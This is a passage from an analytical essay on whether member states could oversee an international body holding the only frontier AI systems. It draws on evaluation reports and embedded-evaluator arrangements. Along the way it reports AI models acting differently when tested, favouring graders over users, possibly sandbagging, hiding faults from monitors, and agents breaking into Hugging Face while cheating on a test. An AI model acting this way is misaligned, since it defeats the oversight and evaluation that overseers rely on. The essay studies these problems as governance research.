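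When a secretariat publishes its reports, small governments get free help from outside experts, as they did with the IAEA's reports on Iran. But those experts can check only what the secretariat publishes. The IMF did not publish the fiscal multiplier it used for Greece, and the World Bank did not publish the original questionnaire answers behind Doing Business.

Members also need to know whether a secretariat follows its publication rules. The IMF's Board asked in 2005 for regular updates on this. *Key Trends in Implementing the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) covers documents that the Board considered in 2023, but the IMF did not publish the report until June 2026, at least 29 months later. The documents themselves may have come out on time, but a director who wanted to correct a bad practice would have learned of the overall trend very late.

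Large states sometimes keep offices of experts at home that duplicate part of a secretariat's work. Hylke Dijkstra, writing about UN peacekeeping, calls these offices "shadow bureaucracies". Their experts can check a proposal before the vote, whereas evaluators usually get involved afterwards. The survey by Liese and colleagues offers some indirect support, since officials from larger economies deferred less to secretariats, but it does not show that their governments made better decisions.

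Most governments cannot afford many such experts. In a 2017 guide to setting up tax policy units, IMF staff reported that most developing economies did not have one. Secretariats thus sometimes help members to depend on them less, although officials who learn from the guide may also learn to see tax policy as the IMF does.

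## How much more a body with the only frontier AI systems would know

A government can hire economists to redo an IMF forecast because the figures and methods exist outside the IMF. AI experts would have much less to work with if one international organization held the only frontier systems, meaning the most capable ones at a given time. No such organization exists, but researchers have published several designs since 2023, which differ a good deal in how much member states would get to see.

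### What members would see

People often call for a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva, but they mean different things by it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, cites a count of 14 proposals and three existing projects that have used the label. Some would test companies' systems or strengthen European computing, while others would build frontier AI jointly. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that CERN's legal immunities and direct funding from governments insulate it from political pressure. Such immunities can also prevent a government from searching the staff's files.

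*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most secretive design. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the work people do. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban large training runs, the computations that produce new models, everywhere else. It would keep its sensitive systems disconnected from outside networks and compartmentalize its scientists' work, and those who leaked secrets could go to prison.

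MAGIC's staff would vet research before sharing it even with researchers from member states. Hausenloy and his co-authors propose this for safety, because a method that lets a small model match a larger one might, if made public, make the largest existing models far more capable. They also expect countries to join for the economic benefits and greater safety, even without access to MAGIC's internal research. *Taking control* (2023) proposes the same consortium, with closed facilities and strict access policies. It also promises the world "democratic oversight" of AI development, but the value of that oversight would depend on what the overseers were cleared to read.

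*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes two less exclusive bodies. A Frontier AI Collaborative would build or buy advanced systems and give a broad group of countries access to them. Its members would need a strong understanding of the risks of present and future models, or they would not consistently maintain the necessary controls. An AI Safety Project would study models supplied by companies. It could divide sensitive information among separate teams, but it would publish its safety findings. Neither body would need a monopoly, so governments could still compare what its staff told them with what companies and universities knew.

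Intelsat, the organization that ran the first global satellite communications network, was more open with its members. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, members had free access to all inventions, technical data and information. They had this right even though an American company, COMSAT, managed the system and the United States started with about 60 per cent of the votes. But Intelsat had trouble getting technical information about military satellites because of American arms export rules. AGI would have more important military uses than communications satellites did, so Forethought suggests that a few founding members might get full access to the technology and the rest more limited access.

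Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) presents the group's draft treaty, published in January 2026, as work in progress whose details are almost certainly wrong in places. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and eight other founding members would share 15 per cent. Companies would build the systems under contract. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and give every founding member a part of them. Leaders of the founding states could also shut down the data centres. These measures guard against a takeover by one country, but founding members would need some other way to know when they had reason to use them.

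The draft treaty's list of members' benefits includes profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy advanced chips, but not the free technical information that Intelsat's members received. Releasing a model would require two-thirds of the votes, but the draft does not list reporting to members among the decisions that need that majority. What members learned would therefore be decided by the default rule, a simple majority, which the United States would hold alone.

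Two other proposals from 2026 would leave the frontier systems with companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an American-led forum to provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a watchdog staffed by independent technical experts, and companies would submit new models to it for up to 30 days (Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026)). A government that doubted either body's assessment could at least ask the company that built the model, or a competitor.

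*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a single global project as one way to relax a treaty that restricts AI development, and assumes that everyone outside the project would remain restricted. It warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any one signatory state.

### A body that produces its own facts

The IMF and the IAEA depend on states for most of their facts, or for access to them. A joint AI body would produce its own data whenever it trained or tested a system or recorded a malfunction. Members could not withhold these data from the staff, and would have them only if the staff passed them on.

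The IAEA's staff sometimes know less than a few of its member states do, as with the suspected reactor in Syria. This would happen less often with a joint AI body, because a satellite can photograph a data centre and perhaps show how much power it uses, but not what the AI system inside can do.

If the body contracted the work out, as Forethought suggests, the contractor would gain this advantage. Its engineers would see the results first, and the secretariat might have to rely on them much as the IMF relies on a finance ministry. Most members would then get information that had passed through both the company and the secretariat. The United States would have more direct access, since half the data centres would be on its territory and the companies Forethought names as possible contractors are American or American-owned.

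The secretariat's lead in skill would also be larger than at the IMF or the IAEA. MAGIC would recruit the leading AI experts and forbid them to work on similar projects after they left. Specialists elsewhere would still understand how such systems work in general, but each year they would have less experience with the newest ones. A government can normally hire people with the technical knowledge that Weber described, if not the inside knowledge, but in this case it might find few people with either.

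The staff could also use the systems to draft papers faster than any ministry could read them, or to predict which delegations would accept a proposal. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that delegation works only as long as the principal can monitor the agent, judge its performance and take the task back. If the agent is far more capable, the relationship "risks inversion", because the agent understands the principal much better than the principal understands the agent. Rost adds that separate checks would then start to fail together, since they all depend on the same ability to oversee.

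Rost is writing about a superintelligent AI with authority to govern, which is a more extreme case than human staff who work with advanced systems. The staff would also face some of this problem. Hausenloy and colleagues describe current models as black boxes whose abilities sometimes surprise their developers. A member state could therefore not know something because the staff had withheld it, or because the staff did not know it either.

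A joint AI body would also issue the official assessment of its own products. The IAEA judges plants that belong to others, but the IMF had a stake in its assessment of Argentina, which already owed it money. Staff who had spent two years building a system would have a similar interest in finding it safe enough to use. Hassabis's watchdog would avoid this conflict by separating the testers from the builders, though the leading AI companies would fund it.

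Members might still formally make the decisions. Under Forethought's draft, they would vote on when to release a model, and a committee of experts would determine, if necessary, whether a system counted as AGI. But if members could not assess the staff's recommendations, they would in effect have handed the decision to the staff, like the board in the earlier example of the eight loans.

The staff of a joint AI body would have a stronger justification for controlling timing and wording than the IMF's staff. A leak about Greece in 2010 could have frightened investors, but a leak from the AI body could help somebody build a dangerous system. The staff would often be right to withhold details, so members would find it hard to tell when the staff were merely protecting themselves.

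### How large the gap in capability could become

At present, outsiders are not far behind. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into a single index. It found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 index points, about the distance from OpenAI's GPT-5 to its GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points.

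More recent results for particular skills show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months on a furniture-assembly reasoning test in September 2026. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the real gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also notes that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the outside firms that run open models for the testers can make the models perform worse.

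Suppose all AI development outside a joint AI body stopped while the body kept developing AI at the recent pace. Epoch's index has been rising by 14 or 15 points a year, so two years would add 28 to 30 points. This is roughly the difference between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2 Pro, and more than three times the recent gap between open and closed models.

Another measure is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a system can complete in half of its attempts. Recent estimates by Anthropic and by Britain's AI Security Institute suggest that this time doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double six times in two years, a 64-fold increase. If the best system at the start could manage a task of two working days, the body's system two years later could manage one of 128 working days, or about six months of full-time work.

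At that rate, task length would grow by a factor of about 2.8 between meetings of a governing body that met every six months. Delegates would have to judge a report about a system substantially more capable than the one they had last learned about, and the report might be out of date by the time they voted.

These figures depend on several assumptions, the first being that outside development stops. Most designs would instead limit the computing power that others may use for a training run. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, while Forethought's draft would require permission only above 10²⁷, a thousand times more. Outsiders could keep improving their systems below either limit as they found more efficient methods, unless members kept lowering it. Outside development could also stall without a treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes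 how the US president might use emergency powers over industry to concentrate computing resources in a government project, though experts disagree about how likely this is. The resulting monopoly would be national rather than international.

The second assumption, that the body keeps up the recent pace, may be weaker. MAGIC would stop building whenever it could not prove its systems safe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits on how smart their systems become, with safeguards in place before each increase. A body without competitors would be under less pressure to hurry, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralized research could be less inventive. But Forethought wants its project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would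 otherwise happen. At half the recent rate, two years would add only 14 or 15 points and three doublings (a factor of eight).

The third assumption is that members start with AI systems as capable as the body's. A country that had relied on open models and got nothing better when development stopped would already be about 8 points behind, so after two years the gap would be 36 to 38 points. A country whose companies had handed over their newest systems but kept copies would start with no gap.

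A capability gap makes members more dependent on what the staff tell them, because they need to know, among other things, what the newest system can do, and they have only weaker tools for working that out. How much they would miss depends on what the staff disclose. A government with only an old system could be very well informed if the staff gave it complete test results and honest reports of malfunctions. Conversely, two companies with equally capable systems may know almost nothing about each other's accidents.

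### What AI companies disclose now

The closest evidence comes from AI companies, which already have systems that outsiders cannot use. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians could verify them without access to the model. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

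This was a fairly generous disclosure, but it still left outsiders dependent on the company. They could check the proofs, but they could not learn from the manuscripts how often the model had failed or how well it did on tasks that OpenAI did not write about. The company also chose when to publish. A government deciding whether such a system was dangerous would care more about the missing facts than about the theorems.

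News of accidents may take longer to reach the people affected. In June 2026, an intrusion linked to an AI company breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September. These dates alone do not show whether the company concealed the intrusion or was slow to detect it. Either way, the government could not respond to an incident in its own system for about three months. At recent rates, the length of the tasks that frontier systems can handle would have grown by about two-thirds in that time.

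A joint AI body might disclose less than companies do. Companies announce results to attract customers and investors, and their competitors and users find faults that the companies would rather not mention. Hausenloy and colleagues quote the chief executive of Anthropic as saying that developers have to give a model to a million people before they discover some of its abilities. A body that kept its systems in an isolated facility would have no public users, so both its members and its staff could learn less about the systems than a company learns about a product.

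The body might also disclose more, because a treaty can require staff to report to governments. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that MAGIC would improve on a situation in which a few companies develop AI behind closed doors. They may be right for a country with no AI industry, whose government already depends on foreign companies that owe it nothing. Even a secretive organization would give that government a vote and a right to ask questions. The countries where the leading companies are based would have more to lose, since their officials can now question several developers and compare the answers.

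Intelsat's members had a further protection that an AI monopoly would weaken. They accepted American dominance in 1964 partly because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, which would strengthen the other members' position when they negotiated permanent rules. Those rules later capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT. Forethought's draft also provides for a renegotiation, within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. But if members had given up their own frontier development by then, they would enter those talks knowing less about the technology than when they joined.

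### What greater ignorance would do to members' choices

In the earlier model of a biased expert, a member should hand a decision to the staff when the staff's bias is less than about 0.29 times W, the width of the range in which the right answer may lie. Suppose the members of a joint AI body must decide what share of its computing power to use for safety tests, and its staff want a share 15 percentage points lower than the members would choose if they knew the facts. While other developers still exist, the members' advisers can narrow the right share to a range of 20 points. After two years without other developers, the advisers can narrow it only to a range of 80 points.

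| | Range of 20 points | Range of 80 points |
|---|---|---|
| Largest bias worth accepting | about 6 points | about 23 points |
| Typical error if members decide alone | about 6 points | about 23 points |
| Typical error if the staff decide | 15 points | 15 points |
| Better choice for members | Decide themselves | Let the staff decide |

The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) rises from about 6 points to 15, although the staff's preferences have not changed and the members have made the better choice both times. The staff get exactly the share they want and don't need to lie to get it.

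The two ranges are invented, and nobody knows how many points of W correspond to 30 points on Epoch's index. If the staff shared everything they learned, the range might stay at 20 points however large the capability gap became. If they shared little, the range could widen within months, even if their systems had hardly improved.

If members believed the bias was 15 points and it was really 40, letting the staff decide would produce a larger error than the 23 points from members deciding alone. Members might also have trouble discovering the mistake. When the Greek forecast failed, the IMF's members could at least see which way its staff had erred. But if a joint AI body kept a system out of use because the staff called it dangerous, or spent too little on testing a system that happened to cause no accident, members might never find out whether the staff had been right.

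## Whether member states could check such a body

The IMF staff who left the fiscal multiplier out of their 2010 report on Greece knew the number, but the staff of a joint AI body might be unable to answer some questions even if they wanted to. Members would be unaware both of what the staff know but do not report and of any AI capabilities or tendencies the staff have not discovered.

Suppose the staff build 100 systems and 20 of them are dangerous. Their tests flag 14 of the 20 and raise no false alarms, but the staff don't report two of the 14. They then tell members that 88 systems are safe, but eight of those are dangerous. An audit that made the staff completely honest would expose only two of the eight, because nobody would know about the six that the tests missed.

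A recent study of the AI company Anthropic involved both restricted access to evidence and difficulty interpreting it. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the researchers at both organizations who saw it had significant doubts about how to read it.

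Members might also need the body's own AI systems to make sense of its reports. Evaluators often work from transcripts of what a system did during training and testing, and there can be far too many for people to read. An older system could search them for known faults but might miss a fault that a more capable system had disguised. If members used the newest system instead, they would be relying on the body's product to check the body. They could first test it by planting known faults in the transcripts and counting how many it found, but this would not show how well it found unforeseen kinds of fault.

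### Which claims an outsider can test

Claims backed by formally verified proofs, such as the proofs OpenAI published in October 2026, are the easiest to check, but a reader still has to confirm that the theorem matches the claim. If the staff proved that a system could never send data out of its building, the proof would cover only the connections in their mathematical description, not a cable they had forgotten to include. Most questions that members care about cannot be answered with a formal proof.

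A measured capability is harder to check because the outsider needs access to the system. If the staff say the system finds 70 per cent of the security flaws in a set of programs, a member state with access can repeat the test. A high score is good evidence that the system has the ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because the system might do better with other tools or more computing power, or might be deliberately underperforming.

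Ordinary outside testing gives evaluators little time for such work. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and tested it on five tasks. Anthropic could edit the published summary, and METR did not try to verify whether the company had complied with its own safety thresholds.

The tests are also reaching their limits. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a system can manage, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June it published three incompatible horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the results robust. By November, the capabilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*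 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

Sixteen hours is only the starting point in the earlier example, where the body's system could manage six-month tasks after two years. To benchmark one such task, somebody would have to pay a skilled person to work on it for six months, and by then the newest system would handle much longer tasks.

Forecasts of danger are even harder to test, since reviewers can examine the argument but not the outcome. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. Such a review can show that an argument is weak, but not that its conclusion is false.

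Reviewers can also accept a forecast and disagree about what it requires. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns a later report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If members of a joint AI body had tied a pause to such a threshold, this disagreement would matter more to them than the agreement about the risk.

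Statements about a system's aims are the hardest to check, because a system may behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, another organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in September 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when they knew they were being tested. A good test result may therefore show only how a system acts under observation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, in later joint work, models increasingly favoured their graders' preferences over users' requests as training went on.

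METR (2026) raised the same problem in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it noted mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Member states would not have this evidence from public use if the body kept its systems in an isolated facility.

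### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. One reason for evaluators to work inside is to catch problems early in development. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier.

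In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably. The table draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

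| Arrangement | Access | Limits on what evaluators may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | No prior approval, but limited redactions, for example of customer data and some details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
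| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from December, with staff whom OpenAI must approve | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo Research's evaluators must involve OpenAI before they talk substantively with an employee the company has not approved in advance. They also cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. None of the four groups can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

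Interviews matter because evaluators do not always know which documents to ask for. At the World Bank, the altered rankings came to light through employees, many of whom had feared for their jobs. Staff at AI companies may already have a similar fear. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them blamed their dismissal on their contacts with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, colleagues who believed the two men would have reason to keep quiet. A joint AI body would need to protect staff who talked to evaluators, even if its secrecy rules were otherwise strict.

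METR's study of research at Anthropic was the first large test of inside access. It began before the September pledge and was separate from it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be closer to 1.3 or 3. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI.

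Outsiders could not easily have found this speed-up alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself cautions that the index behind this figure covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

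METR conceded that the redactions meant the public had to trust its judgment more than was ideal. The public had also had to trust METR in a 2025 review, when METR asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions the assessment would depend on but could not publish the answers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions in the new report made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

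A joint AI body without competitors would have no commercial reason to redact evidence, though it might need to do so for security. It could still show the full evidence to a small group of delegates with security clearance. Transluce will do something similar by giving its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Governments without a delegate in the group would have to trust those that had one, much as most IAEA members have to trust a few intelligence services.

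Members would also have to decide who chose and paid the evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. METR's study of Opus 5.5 and Transluce's pilot are unpaid, which removes one source of pressure, but both still depend on the company for access. Members of a joint AI body could pay evaluators from a fund outside the secretariat's control and write the evaluators' access into the treaty.

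Checking such a body would also take skill, which money and a legal right of access would not supply. Evaluators now gain experience on systems from several developers. METR has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can notice when one of them does something unusual. If all frontier development moved into one body, the first people to evaluate it would bring this experience, but their successors would have learned all they knew about frontier systems from the organization they were supposed to check.

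### Other ways to check

Members could send in separate teams that answered to different governments. This would make concealment harder, because the staff would have to give every team the same false story. It would also help catch honest mistakes if the teams used different methods. In the example of the 20 dangerous systems, one set of tests missed six. If a second team was equally good and its mistakes were unrelated to the first team's, together they would miss about two. If the six systems passed by recognizing both teams' tests, the teams would still miss all six. The teams would need original records rather than summaries by the secretariat, and each additional team would increase the risk of a leak.

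Access to the same models would let members ask their own questions without relying on a report. They would need the version the staff were using, enough computing power to test it properly, and the freedom to test it without telling the staff what they were looking for. This would be a good check on claims about capabilities, but it would reveal much less about how the staff had trained the system or what had gone wrong in the process. It would also give every member a tool that some might use for spying or cyberattacks, so governments might agree to it only for weaker models.

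Computing records resemble the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. Meters that the staff could not alter would record how much computing the data centres did, and inspectors would compare the total with the training runs the staff had declared. If the declared runs accounted for 90 per cent of the total, members could ask about the rest. But the Anthropic study shows how much such records could miss. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. A member that had monitored only that computing power would have seen nothing to explain why the pace doubled.

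Publishing evaluations would let universities and campaign groups review them at little expense to small governments. These reviewers could spot a poor survey or a conclusion that did not follow, as METR did. But they could not repeat the tests without a comparable system, and redactions might leave them little to examine.

| Remedy | If no comparable system exists outside the body |
|---|---|
| Comparing the body's claims with a rival's system | Fails completely |
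| Published evaluations | Mostly fail, except for formal proofs and errors of reasoning |
| Evaluators inside the body | Work at first, then weaken as experience from elsewhere becomes outdated |
| Separate teams | Still work against concealment, less well against shared mistakes |
| Member access to the same models | Still works for capabilities |
| Computing records | Still work, but only for how much computing the body does |

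The remaining remedies all depend on access that the body itself grants. The IAEA could no longer monitor Iran's uranium when its inspectors lost access to the plants, but satellites and national intelligence services could still supply some information. If a joint AI body withdrew access to its models, members would have no other source for most of what they wanted to know. They would therefore need an automatic response, such as halting new training runs whenever evaluators reported that the staff had refused a request. Transluce has a mild version of this protection, since it can publish which access requests OpenAI declined.

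### Why members might manage

Members of a joint AI body would have far more power over it than outside evaluators have over a company. They would fund it and could dismiss its head, and some would host its data centres, where their officials could cut the electricity. At present, companies decide what most evaluators see, and the accord that company leaders signed at the White House in September is voluntary. A treaty could make such access mandatory.

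Governments would also hear a good deal informally, because the staff would include citizens of many countries, and those on loan from a ministry would expect to return to it. A government with 30 of its citizens among 1,000 staff would probably learn of a serious accident even if the official report didn't mention it. The study of UN hiring discussed earlier suggests that governments already use such appointments to gain sensitive information. Secrecy would be harder to maintain in a large international staff than in a company whose employees hope to profit from its shares.

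The Anthropic study also gives this argument some support. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team conducted about 15 interviews, had access to wide-ranging internal data, and wrote a report of around 100 pages. In 11 weeks the team reached many conclusions that McCandlish said matched his own. A small group of skilled outsiders can therefore catch up with insiders quickly on a well-defined question. But Anthropic wanted the study to succeed, and two of its best-informed researchers met METR frequently and spent substantial time collecting data. Staff with something to hide would not be so helpful.

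Member states would hold these powers very unequally. The host of the data centres could cut off their electricity, while a member with no citizens on the technical staff would have no means of control and no informal information from inside the body. Strict separation between teams, as in the MAGIC proposal, would also limit what any one employee could report home. The threat to withhold money might weaken over time as governments came to depend on the body. The United States could cut its payments to UNEP without harming itself much, but a government whose hospitals and army relied on the body's systems would hesitate to do the same.

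Member states' citizens on the staff could tell their governments only what the staff knew. Shared use of the systems would do more to uncover what the staff had failed to discover. If ministries, universities and hospitals in many countries used the same systems every day, they would find faults that a test had missed, and a system would be less able to detect when somebody was watching for a particular fault. Daily use would also train people outside the secretariat.

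But shared use covers only the systems that the body releases. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were internal and unreleased. A joint AI body would probably also hold back its most capable systems, because wider use could be dangerous. If the staff used such a system for their own research, members would depend on the body's evaluators to find out what the system was doing.
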